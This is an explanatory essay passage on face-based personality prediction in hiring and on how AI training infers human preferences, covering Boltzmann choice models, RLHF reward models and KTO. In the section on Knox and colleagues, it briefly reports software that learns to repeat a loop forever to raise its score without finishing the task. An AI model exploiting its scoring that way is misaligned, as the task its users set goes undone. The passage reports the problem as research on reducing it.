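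Guenzel and colleagues compared photographs directly with careers, without using a questionnaire. They ran an updated version of the same algorithm on the LinkedIn photographs of 96,909 people with MBAs from American business schools. They then ranked people by how "desirable" their photo personality was, based on the mix of the five scores associated with a better outcome. In their first jobs after graduating, men in the top fifth earned 8.4% more than men in the bottom fifth, and for women the difference was 11.8%. The desirable mix depended on the outcome, as extraversion was associated with higher pay but a lower-ranked business school.

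The pay gaps are small compared with the overall spread in pay. The middle half of men earned between about $89,000 and $179,000. If pay is roughly log-normal, a gap of 8.4% between the top and bottom fifths corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.06. Guenzel and colleagues acknowledge that most of the variation remains unexplained, but reply that business school rank is also a weak predictor and employers use it anyway. The pay figures are also estimates, which the data company Revelio Labs calculates from facts such as job title, employer, location and seniority. The study can therefore show which faces are associated with well-paid kinds of job, but it can't show who does a job well.

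### Whether prediction needs a theory

People who doubt that faces are linked to character may still want to use the scores if they work. Marginal Revolution's *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), a post on an economics blog, praises the study and takes for granted that machine learning allows no simple description of the five traits. Guenzel and colleagues suggest that genes, hormones and other people's reactions could each connect faces with personality, but they leave it to other researchers to identify the mechanism.

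This algorithm does contain a theory, since it learned to reproduce answers to a Big Five questionnaire. A company could avoid that by training a model directly on job performance, but it should then stop calling the output "conscientiousness". It would still need to know why the model worked. If employers had always favoured people with strong jaws, a model trained on careers would learn that strong jaws predict success, even if they had nothing to do with how well anyone works. An employer who used the model would repeat the old preference and help keep the prediction true.

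*The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) criticizes machine learning for bringing physiognomy back into the scientific literature. A model can tell two sets of photographs apart by features that have nothing to do with character. ZME Science reports one of the paper's examples, a study that claimed to detect sexual orientation from faces. The study relied on students to hold their chins at exactly 90 degrees, so differences in head position could have been mistaken for differences in their faces. Grooming, clothes and being able to afford a good photographer could mislead a hiring model in the same way, and all are related to social class.

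An article from McGill University adds that a model tested on many traits with few photographs will succeed on some of them by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain a result from 96,909 people, but a large sample doesn't rule out differences in grooming or class as the cause. Guenzel and colleagues did adjust for attractiveness, race, age, business school, facial expression, glasses and blurred pictures, which reduced the pay gap from 8.4% to 4.3% for men and from 11.8% to 4.7% for women. They don't list an adjustment for family background, and software estimated the attractiveness scores, so grooming or class could still explain some of the remaining gap.

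They also found that scores from LinkedIn photographs closely matched scores from school directory pictures taken about eight years earlier on average. Humantic AI and Crystal lacked this kind of stability, and it makes the scores less likely to be a product of lighting or pose in a single picture. But facial features such as jaw width also change little over eight years, so stable scores don't show that the photographs reveal personality. In a later version, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) report that people tend to enter occupations that value the traits inferred from their photographs, and earn more when they do. That fits their view that the photographs reveal personality, but it would also happen if employers in each field preferred people whose faces matched their idea of the job.

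### How a useless tool can treat groups equally

Audits of hiring software in the United States often look for adverse impact, which occurs when an employer's methods reject people from a protected group at a higher rate than others. New York City, for example, requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools. A check for adverse impact can reveal discrimination, but a tool can pass it without measuring anything about the applicants.

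Suppose 1,200 of the shop's 2,000 applicants are women and 800 are men, and the software secretly gives each applicant a random number. If the shop interviews the top 10%, it will see about 120 women and 80 men, which is 10% of each group. If 30% of all applicants would do the job well, so would about 30% of those it interviews. The shop would therefore treat the groups equally without learning anything about the applicants.

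Individual scores can be unstable even when group figures are stable. In the audit, Crystal's median Dominance score was 5 and its median Influence score was 10 in every run, but the students' rankings changed considerably. An employer who compared only the medians would have missed this instability.

Guenzel and colleagues point out that programmers can also deliberately set a screening algorithm to give equal outcomes across demographic groups. One way is to select the top 10% of women and the top 10% of men separately. This would equalize outcomes even if the scores were based on something irrelevant to the job, such as surnames.

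Genuine personality tests tend to do well on this check too. Sackett and colleagues report that Black Americans score slightly higher than white Americans on conscientiousness questionnaires, by 0.07 standard deviations, while white Americans score 0.79 standard deviations higher on cognitive ability tests. An employer worried about discrimination therefore has a good reason to prefer the personality test, regardless of how well it predicts performance.

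Equal rates across groups also don't determine how a tool chooses within each group. Guenzel and colleagues ask whether it is acceptable for an employer to reject some white men because their faces predict a less desirable personality than other white men's. They say they are not advocating such screening. An applicant can practise for an interview or study for a knowledge test, but even if he became more conscientious, his face might not show it.

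## Models of human choice used to infer what people want

Recommendation systems, household robots and chatbots need some idea of what people want. Their designers often have them estimate this from people's actions, choices or ratings, which is called reward inference. It always requires a human model, such as the hypothetical shop's assumption that any customer who stayed to talk to an assistant had wanted help.

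Some systems learn from demonstrations. A person does the task, and the software looks for values that would explain the person's actions. If a driver keeps taking a longer road that avoids a school, the software might infer that avoiding the school matters more to her than saving two minutes. Engineers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward, a number that scores what happens, and searches for the actions that maximize it.

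Other systems learn from pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two options, such as two chatbot answers, and picks the better one. This method suits tasks that people can judge more easily than perform.

### The rule that links values to choices

People make slips, so a learner that expected them always to choose what they value most would soon meet behaviour it could not explain. Designers therefore usually assume Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better options more often but not always:

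P(a) = exp(β × v(a)) / Σ exp(β × v(b))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, v(a) is what a is worth to them, and exp(x) is e raised to the power x. The sign Σ means adding up the same expression for every option b the person could have chosen, including a. The emotion classifier used this calculation to turn its scores into percentages.

The constant β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose one option is worth 10 and another 9. With β = 0 the person chooses at random, with β = 1 she picks the better option 73% of the time, and with β = 5 she picks it 99% of the time.

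The name comes from physics, where Ludwig Boltzmann used a similar formula for the energies of molecules, but the idea that people choose this way comes from mathematical psychology. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, trace it to work by Roger Shepard in 1957 and Duncan Luce in 1959. Luce's version implies that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available.

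That is a claim about people, and it can be wrong. Suppose a café's customers choose tea and coffee equally often, and the café then offers the same coffee in a blue cup as well. The rule predicts that tea's share of orders will drop from a half to a third, because there are now three options, but tea drinkers would presumably keep ordering tea.

A more serious problem is that the rule treats every departure from the best choice as random noise. Random errors average out over many choices, but when a person makes the same mistake every day, the learner infers that they want the result.

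### Scoring a chatbot's answers

With only two options, the Boltzmann rule becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots:

P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

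P(1 beats 2) is the probability that an annotator prefers the first answer, and r₁ and r₂ are the scores that a program called a reward model gives the two answers. Dividing the top and bottom of the middle expression by exp(r₁) gives the one on the right. The formula leaves out β because doubling β would have the same effect as doubling every score.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. If they prefer the first answer in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

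The comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. The size of a difference depends entirely on how often annotators choose the lower-scoring answer. If they preferred the first answer every time, the best-fitting difference would grow without limit, even if they thought that answer was only slightly better.

### A customer who doesn't like waiting

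Suppose the shop's website offers a customer toaster A today or toaster B in seven days. A is worth 10 to her and B is worth 12, in the sense that she would be happier owning B. But like many people, she gives less weight to things that come later. Psychologists often describe this with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a value by 1 + k × delay. If the delay is in days and her k is 0.1, then at the moment of choosing B counts for

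12 / (1 + 0.1 × 7) = 7.06

With β = 1, the probability that she picks A is 1 / (1 + exp(−(10 − 7.06))), or about 95%.

A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality without discounting infers from the 95% that A is worth 2.94 more to her than B. In fact B is worth 2 more, so the estimate is off by 4.94 and ranks the toasters in the wrong order. More data would only make the wrong estimate more precise. After 10,000 choices by customers like her, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.09 on either side of 2.94. Based on this estimate, the shop might reasonably stop selling B.

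The learner would also pass the usual test. It predicts that these customers will pick A 95% of the time, and they do.

### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from biases

Having the learner estimate the discounting along with the values may not fix the problem, because many combinations of the two predict exactly the same choice. In each row of this table, the customer picks A about 95% of the time.

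| Value of B, if A is worth 10 | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| 7.06 | Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, no discounting |
| 12 | The same, but with k = 0.1 |
| 56.5 | The same, but with k = 1 |
| 12.94 | β = −1, so she tends to pick what she values less |
| 10 | She has no preference and picks A from habit 95% of the time |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function, which covers everything the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Even a learner that could predict the person perfectly in every situation could not rule out any reward function, because every reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs what the person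 does. Regret is the value a machine loses by not acting optimally. Whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, its regret is therefore at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and found that this preference doesn't help identify what a person wants. Two of the simplest explanations are that the person wants nothing and acts from habit, and that she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does at each moment. Each is hardly longer than a description of her behaviour. A realistic explanation is longer because it has to include the details of human biases. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers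 affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Choosing the simplest account of a person's behaviour can't even distinguish her values from their exact opposite. Any account of what she wants and how she pursues it has a counterpart with both reversed, in which she hates what she seemed to love and reliably does what she hates. The counterpart predicts the same behaviour, and its program needs only a couple of extra minus signs.

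Armstrong and Mindermann proved that their results about the odd explanations hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that a realistic account is much longer, and they support this with informal arguments. The result about opposite values doesn't depend on that conjecture.

Better experiments narrow the possible explanations but can still leave more than one. If the shop offered both toasters today, the customer would pick B about 88% of the time, and the learner would discover that the delay affects her choice. It still couldn't tell whether the delay makes her misjudge a toaster she would be happier with or whether she cares a lot about having a toaster this week. Both explanations can predict the same choices for every possible delay. If the delay misleads her, the shop might help by reminding her how long a toaster lasts,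 but if she cares that much about having one this week, it should let her buy A without trying to change her mind.

Someone has to decide which departures from the rule count as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call such decisions normative assumptions and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no description of what is can establish what ought to be. They don't think the problem is hopeless, because people constantly judge each other's wants and errors and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that a designer could try to write down.

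But the agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. A designer who decides that a choice was a mistake may therefore be applying one culture's standards to everyone who uses the system. Asking people about their own values isn't a reliable alternative, because their answers can change with the order of the questions.

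### How much a small error matters

No model of human choice will ever be perfect, so designers need to know whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They assumed that a learner with the correct model would recover the person's values.

They measured the error in a human model with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. Their first theorem applies when actions can vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. It shows that for any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like, but whose values are very far from the ones the learner infers.

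In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a learner uses her choice to infer θ (theta), which also lies between 0 and 1. A high θ means that she likes numbers near 1, and a low θ means that she likes numbers near 0. The learner assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational. This is correct unless her θ is almost 0, in which case she vastly overrates a tiny interval around 1. When she picks 1, the learner infers that θ is close to 1, when in fact it is close to 0.

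The two models hardly differ because the interval is so narrow. The person's probability curve has a very tall spike at 1, but the spike contains almost none of the probability. Hong and colleagues admit that this makes the case contrived, since the bias has to be exactly at the actions the learner happened to observe, and the person would rarely choose anything close to them.

The theorem as printed also slightly overstates the learner's error. It puts the squared error above half of the largest squared difference between any two possible values. If θ lies between 0 and 1, that bound is 0.5, but a learner who infers 0.5 can't be off by more than 0.5, which gives a squared error of at most 0.25. The construction does produce an error of about half the range or more, which is still very large.

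The second theorem is more encouraging. It applies when the models are strongly log-concave, which means that a graph of the logarithm of an action's probability against the person's values, θ, must bend downwards everywhere. Once an action starts to become less likely as θ rises, it can't become more likely again. For example, raising the value of chocolate shouldn't make a person who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla.

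Hong and colleagues found a simple exception to this, though it sounds like common sense. On a grid of nine squares, going up from the centre is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. It is the best move only when θ is below 4 or above 6, so a sensible person's probability of going up would fall and then rise again as θ increases.

When the condition holds,

average of (θ̂ − θ)² ≤ (2/c) × D

where θ is the person's true value, θ̂ is the learner's estimate, and D is the divergence between the person's behaviour and the assumed model, averaged over the situations the person meets. The number c is the least amount by which the curve bends. Halving the error in the human model therefore halves the limit on the squared error in the inferred values.

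Let θ be the difference in value between the two toasters. The discounting customer's behaviour differs from the learner's model by D = 1.83, and c is about 0.048 over the relevant range. The squared error can therefore be at most 77, and it is actually 4.94², or about 24. With a much better model, where D = 0.01 and c is the same, the squared error would be at most 0.42, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.65.

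The guarantee weakens when people choose one option much more often than the other. The curve bends by 0.25 when customers pick A 50% of the time, but by only 0.048 at 95% and 0.01 at 99%. Near-certain choices show which option people prefer but give little information about how much they prefer it.

Hong and colleagues also derived an upper limit on D for short-sighted people, but it can be far too loose to use. Their grid experiments had five actions, a top reward of 3 and an assumed discount factor of 0.98, meaning that each step's reward counts for 98% as much as the previous one's. For a person whose factor is 0.9, the formula allows D to be as high as 1,200, which is no help in estimating an unknown reward that had to lie between 1 and 4.

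The experiments are therefore better evidence than the formulas. On three small grids, simulated people either underestimated the chance of slipping into lava or cared too little about later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, the learner had to infer where the pad was from how someone flew. Some simulated pilots misjudged the engines, and others had not finished learning the game. In each experiment, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

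The team then collected flights from 10 colleagues at Berkeley and trained a program to imitate them. These pilots tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed skilled flying would infer the wrong location for the pad. The estimate improved steadily as the researchers blended more of the real pilots' behaviour into the assumed model.

This result is encouraging, but blending in the true behaviour moves the model directly towards the truth. A designer who doesn't know the truth might correct one bias and leave another that had been cancelling it out. The learner also had to estimate only one number, whereas a chatbot's reward model has to score almost any text.

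### When knowing the bias helps

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared many biases by simulating people who had them. They used simulations because nobody can look up a real person's true reward to check the learner's answer. The biases included short-sightedness, optimism, overconfidence about controlling random events, and loss aversion as prospect theory describes it. The learner tried to identify each simulated person's values from a list of possibilities, 64 in the main experiment.

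When the learner treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one example, a short-sighted person on a grid walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The learner models her as having noticed both, so it infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much to her as the larger one, or more.

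In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The toaster example shows why this is likely but not certain. A learner that assumes k = 0.05 instead of the true 0.1 concludes that A is worth 0.47 more than B, which is still the wrong order but half the error of ignoring the discounting. At k = 0.15, it gets the order right, with an error of the same size in the other direction. Assuming any k between 0 and 0.2 is better than ignoring the discounting, but assuming a k above 0.2 is worse.

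Chan and colleagues were surprised to find that biased people can be easier to learn from than rational ones, if the learner knows the bias. In a driving simulation, they gave a driver one of four sets of values. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever her values were, so the learner gave her true values a probability of about 25%, no better than a guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged if she cared little about speed but went off the road to overtake if she cared a lot, which raised the probability to about 50%.

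Random errors can be informative for the same reason. A perfectly rational customer who can have either toaster today always takes B, whether it is worth slightly more than A or a hundred times as much. A customer who sometimes chooses wrongly does so less often as the difference in value grows, so the learner can estimate that difference from how often she errs. This requires an accurate model of how she makes mistakes, which Chan and colleagues could supply only because they had programmed the mistakes themselves.

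### Options that a person never considered

The Boltzmann formula adds up a term for every option the person could have chosen. To use it, the designer has to list those options, and the list may not match the ones the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught his eye. He never noticed a cheaper packet with more peanuts. If a robot assumes he saw both, it concludes that he likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

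Repeated purchases quickly make the robot almost certain. Suppose it starts by assigning equal probability to the flashy packet being worth 2 more to him and to the cheap one being worth 2 more. With β = 1, each purchase of the flashy packet multiplies the odds that he prefers it by e², or about 7.4, so after three purchases the robot assigns that preference a probability of 99.8%. If the robot's model had included the fact that he noticed only one packet, the purchases would have provided no evidence about which he preferred.

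Freedman and colleagues sorted these errors by whether the best option was available to the person and how the robot's list differed from the person's. They simulated each type of error 24 times on small grids. The table shows the average regret. Regret is how much worse the robot did with the wrong list than with the correct one, judged by the person's true values. A negative figure means the robot did better with the wrong list.

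| Was the best option open to the person? | The robot's list | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of the person's options and some others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the person's options and some others | −0.001 |
| No | All of the person's options and some others | 0.228 |
| No | Some of the person's options and some others | 2.059 |

The errors did little damage on average when the person could choose the best option, and the median regret was zero for every type. The last row is much worse because a person with only bad options picks the least bad, which may be the worst on the robot's list. In one simulation, every route open to the person crossed lava, and she took the one with slightly less. The robot's list contained only that route and shorter ones with less lava, so the robot inferred that she liked both lava and long walks,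 when in fact she disliked both.

A few extreme cases produced most of that average. The worst had a regret of 24.7, and the 24 trials varied so much that the average of 2.059 has a standard error of about 1.3. The ranking of the types is more believable than the exact figures.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers use a longer list when in doubt, which makes the last type of error less likely. But the peanuts are an example of the error in the row above it, since the robot's list included the better packet that the shopper had missed. Suppose the shop's website shows discounts only as pictures, which a blind customer's screen reader can't read out, so she pays full price every time. A learner that assumes she saw every offer will infer that she doesn't care about money, and may show her more expensive things.

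### Whether people compare outcomes or decisions

Comparisons raise another psychological question, which is what people are comparing. When annotators judge two short clips of a robot at work, RLHF normally assumes that they add up the rewards within each clip and tend to prefer the larger total. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge how far each clip departs from the best possible decisions. They call this departure regret, and for a task without chance events they define it as

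regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given position.

Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1, so V(start) is −5. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in another, two steps away. The rewards add up to −2 in both clips, so the usual model predicts that people will be indifferent. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first clip and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second, so the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first, as most readers probably do.

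Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The participants learned to drive a van around a grid with a destination, roadblocks, coins and sheep, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers were left with 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

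The regret model predicted people's choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the usual model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving the choices people actually made a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively, so neither model came close to explaining every choice. With plenty of data, both models led to a van that drove nearly as well as possible, but with less data the regret model did so more often.

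The usual model also has a limitation that no amount of data can fix. If the van's reward is −1 for each step, adding 2 makes it +1, and the van should then drive around forever instead of arriving. But the change adds the same amount to the total reward of any two clips of equal length, so people who judged by total reward would make the same comparisons in both cases.

The regret model makes its own strong assumption that people can recognize a good decision. Knox and colleagues note that this will be less true where people have less expertise. An annotator with no medical training may prefer a confident answer about a rash to a better one that recommends a test.

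Their later paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), helps explain why RLHF works as well as it does despite its doubtful model of human choice. It examined what happens if people judge by regret but the software assumes that they judge by total reward. The software then learns how much worse each action is than the best one available, rather than learning the reward. If it learns these differences exactly, maximizing them still leads it to choose the best actions.

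The best action in any situation should score exactly 0, but small errors can push the learned scores slightly above 0. If this happens around a loop, the software can increase its total score by repeating the loop forever instead of finishing the task. Knox and colleagues identified this problem and a way to reduce it, using artificial preferences that followed the regret model perfectly.

They also applied the idea to chatbots. The methods that developers used for ChatGPT and similar systems score each reply separately and ignore its effect on the rest of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, since a good reply may be a question that only helps two turns later. It makes more sense if annotators already consider where the conversation is heading when they judge a reply. Comparisons of clips of a delivery van can't show whether annotators do this.

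### Whose wants come out most distorted

Using a single model of human choice for everyone does the most harm to the people it fits least. Suppose four customers all value toaster A at 10 and toaster B at 12, but differ in how steeply they discount. For the customer who doesn't discount, the learner correctly infers that B is worth 2 more than A. For a customer with a discount rate k of 0.02, the learner still puts B ahead, but by only 0.53. If k is 0.1, it puts A ahead by 2.94, and if k is 0.3, by 6.13. A customer whose only toaster has just broken may look like a steep discounter, and so may one who isn't sure of being home for a delivery next week.

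The other studies suggest that beginners and people with few or poor options are also at risk. A learning system that assumes skill will treat beginners' clumsiness as intentional, as with the pilots who crashed short of the landing pad. When people have few or poor options, the system may treat whatever they settled for as what they like. Both groups could benefit a lot from a system that correctly inferred what they wanted.

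Training language models on human preferences raises a further problem, because it combines many people's choices into one score. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer short answers to long ones by 1 unit, and the other 30%, who are new to the subject and need the explanations, prefer long answers by 5 units. If everyone follows the Bradley-Terry rule exactly, short answers win about 51% of the comparisons. A reward model that ignores who made each choice will score short answers about 0.05 units higher, although the average preference is 0.8 units in favour of long ones. A chatbot that maximizes only this score will give everyone short answers.

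The minority loses because a choice between two answers reveals little about how strong a preference is. Someone who prefers long answers by 3 picks them 95% of the time, and someone who prefers them by 5 picks them only slightly more often, 99% of the time. Averaging the preferences would favour the minority here, but it assumes that one person's 5 means the same as another's, which no set of comparisons can establish. Hong and colleagues point out that reward learning doesn't specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values. A developer who trains one reward model on everyone's pooled choices makes both decisions implicitly.

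## Prospect theory used as a training objective

The Boltzmann rule treats people's errors as random noise, although psychologists have described many of them in detail. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method for training chatbots, builds one of these descriptions, prospect theory, into its formula (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., *KTO*, 2024). Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to explain how people choose between gambles.

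### Gains, losses and a reference point

In prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, such as what they have now. Their sensitivity diminishes further from that point, so the difference between winning $100 and $200 feels larger than the difference between $1,100 and $1,200. They are also loss-averse, which means that a loss feels worse than a gain of the same size feels good. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version combines all three features in a value function:

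v(z) = (z − z₀)^α if z is at least z₀

v(z) = −λ × (z₀ − z)^α if z is below z₀

Here z is the outcome, z₀ is the reference point, α sets how quickly sensitivity diminishes, and λ is the extra weight on losses. In their experiments the median α was 0.88 and the median λ was 2.25. With these figures, winning $100 has a value of about 57.5 and losing $100 a value of about −129.5. If we ignore how people perceive probabilities, someone with these values would accept a coin toss with a possible loss of $100 only if the possible win were at least about $251.

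The theory deals with probabilities separately, through a weighting function that gives extreme outcomes more weight than their actual probabilities justify.

Loss aversion is easy to confuse with a dislike of risk. A Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health press release, *Global Study Confirms Influential Theory Behind Loss Aversion*, defines it as preferring small guaranteed outcomes to larger risky ones. But diminishing sensitivity alone can make someone prefer a sure $50 to a coin toss that pays $105 or nothing, even though neither option involves a loss. *KTO* makes a similar mistake when it illustrates loss aversion with a person who takes a sure $60 over a gamble that pays $100 with 80% probability and $60 otherwise. That gamble never pays less than $60, and its expected value is $92, not the $80 given in the paper.

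### From thumbs up and thumbs down to a training loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular alternative to KTO, trains a chatbot on pairs of answers. It uses the Bradley-Terry model but doesn't need a separate reward model. KTO needs only single answers labeled "good" or "bad", and developers can collect these labels from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Training adjusts the chatbot to reduce a number called the training loss, which is unrelated to losses in prospect theory.

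The calculation starts by comparing the chatbot with a copy that doesn't change during training. For a question x and an answer y,

r = ln(probability that the chatbot gives y / probability that the copy gives y)

If training has made an answer 148 times as likely, r is about 5. The value of r takes the place of the money in a gamble.

The reference point z₀ is the average r over the answers that the chatbot would now give. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the chatbot and the copy. Generating new answers would be slow, so the software instead pairs each question in a small batch of examples with the answer to a different question and averages r over these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, the software sets z₀ to zero.

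The value of an answer is then

λ_D × σ(β × (r − z₀)) if its label is "good"

λ_U × σ(β × (z₀ − r)) if its label is "bad"

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The weights λ_D and λ_U apply to desirable and undesirable answers, and β sets how quickly the curve levels off. The training loss for each example is its weight minus its value.

Suppose r = 5, z₀ = 1, β = 0.1 and both weights are 1. An answer labeled "good" has a value of σ(0.4), or about 0.60, and a training loss of 0.40. If the same answer were labeled "bad", its value would be 0.40 and its loss 0.60. Training reduces the loss by making answers labeled "good" more likely and those labeled "bad" less likely.

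### What changed between the theory and the method

| Prospect theory | KTO |
|---|---|
| The outcome is an amount of money | The outcome is r, the change in an answer's log probability |
| The reference point belongs to the person choosing | The reference point is an average of r |
| Value follows a power curve with α = 0.88 | Value follows an S-shaped curve that levels off |
| Losses count 2.25 times as much as gains | Good and bad answers have equal weights by default |
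| People give extreme outcomes too much weight | The method leaves this out |

Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power curve because its exponent made training numerically unstable. They left out the weighting function because people don't see the full range of answers a chatbot could give. But people don't see r either, since a reader can't tell how much more likely training has made an answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues defend their rough estimate of the reference point by noting that people also give too much weight to examples they have seen recently. This doesn't show that anyone's reference point resembles an average over mismatched questions and answers.

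The default weights remove loss aversion. For most uses, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones, and any ratio above 1 reverses human loss aversion. They also tested counting each bad example twice as much as a good one, close to the 2.25 of the original theory. The score on BIG-Bench Hard, which contains difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6 to 30.5. The score on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, fell from 53.5 to 47.0, though a programming score rose slightly.

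### How well KTO trains chatbots

The original experiments used Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7 to 30 billion, and GPT-4 judged most of the answers. KTO did about as well as DPO when both followed supervised fine-tuning, in which a model first learns to imitate good answers. Without that step, KTO did better on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still outperformed its DPO counterpart after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the good examples.

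On another model, Zephyr, switching from DPO to KTO raised the GSM8K score from 40.0 to 53.5 but lowered the score on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, from 36.5 to 31.2. When human judges compared answers from a third model, Mistral 7B, with those in its data set, they preferred the model's answers 72.9% of the time after KTO and 62.1% after DPO.

Later comparisons have been less favourable to KTO. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on mathematics with the same software and data for every method. At 1.5 billion parameters, KTO scored 51.2% on GSM8K and DPO 49.1%, but at 7 billion DPO led by 83.9% to 80.2%. Li also tested 19 alternatives to DPO at the smaller size, including KTO, and none was significantly better than DPO.

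*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) compared eleven methods on a conversation test. Averaged over four models, KTO scored 8.78 and came tenth, while DPO scored 9.05. The paper's own two methods came first and second, which is a reason for some caution about its rankings. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) also ranks its own method above KTO. *Safe at the Margins* (2025), a study of safety training for Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, found KTO unstable and suggested the reference point as the cause.

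KTO did better than DPO in one of the safety tests in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). The researchers trained a model on prompts about cybercrime and tested it on prompts about violence and physical harm. Without supervised fine-tuning, 76.5% of its answers were safe after KTO, compared with 58.1% after DPO. But in a summarization test on a different model, KTO's win rate was 38 percentage points lower on news articles than on the Reddit posts used for training. Across all the tests, the method of adapting a model to new material mattered more than the training formula.

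KTO remains a sensible option for developers who have only single ratings, but the comparisons don't support a general advantage over DPO.

### Why good training results don't show how people value text

Designers can use a psychological theory to inspire a training formula or to make a claim about users. A formula inspired by prospect theory succeeds if it trains good chatbots, even if the theory is false. But only evidence about people can support the claim that users value text the way the formula describes.

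*KTO* treats prospect theory as more than inspiration when it suggests that successful training methods "work in part because they reflect human biases in decision-making". Its best evidence is that removing the reference point from the formula lowered the GSM8K score by 4.0 points, and replacing the S-shaped curve with one that bends the same way everywhere lowered it by 11.0. These results show that the curve helps training, but GSM8K tests mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong regardless of how anyone feels about it, and the ratings in this experiment were synthetic rather than human. *Step-KTO* (2025) goes further, using the same value function with labels from a program that checks whether the final answer matches the correct one.

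Ethayarajh and colleagues offer another explanation that does not involve human values. The curve is steepest at the reference point, so answers near it have the most influence on training. When β × (r − z₀) is 4 or −4, the slope is only about 7% of its maximum. If an answer labelled "good" keeps becoming less likely during training, the label may be wrong, and giving that answer little weight limits the effect of the mistake. The same property can also cause KTO to give almost no weight to correct examples that are hard to learn.

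DPO also belongs to the family of "human-aware losses" defined in *KTO*, but this doesn't prove much, because the definition requires a reference point and a value function that never decreases, but not loss aversion.

The follow-up *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) adds the distorted perception of probability that KTO left out. Training on a chatbot's newly generated answers usually works better than training on a fixed collection, and the paper attributes this partly to how people perceive probabilities. On a test of following instructions, new answers gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as the fixed collection did. Training on the fixed collection with a modified formula closed the gap.

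This is better evidence than an explanation made up after the fact, because the change came from the theory and then worked. But Liu and colleagues assumed that people's perception of probabilities has the same shape for text as for money, since measuring it over so many possible outputs would be intractable. Their changes also helped with mathematics. The method regularly updates the comparison copy and limits the influence of some words. Either step could improve training for ordinary technical reasons.

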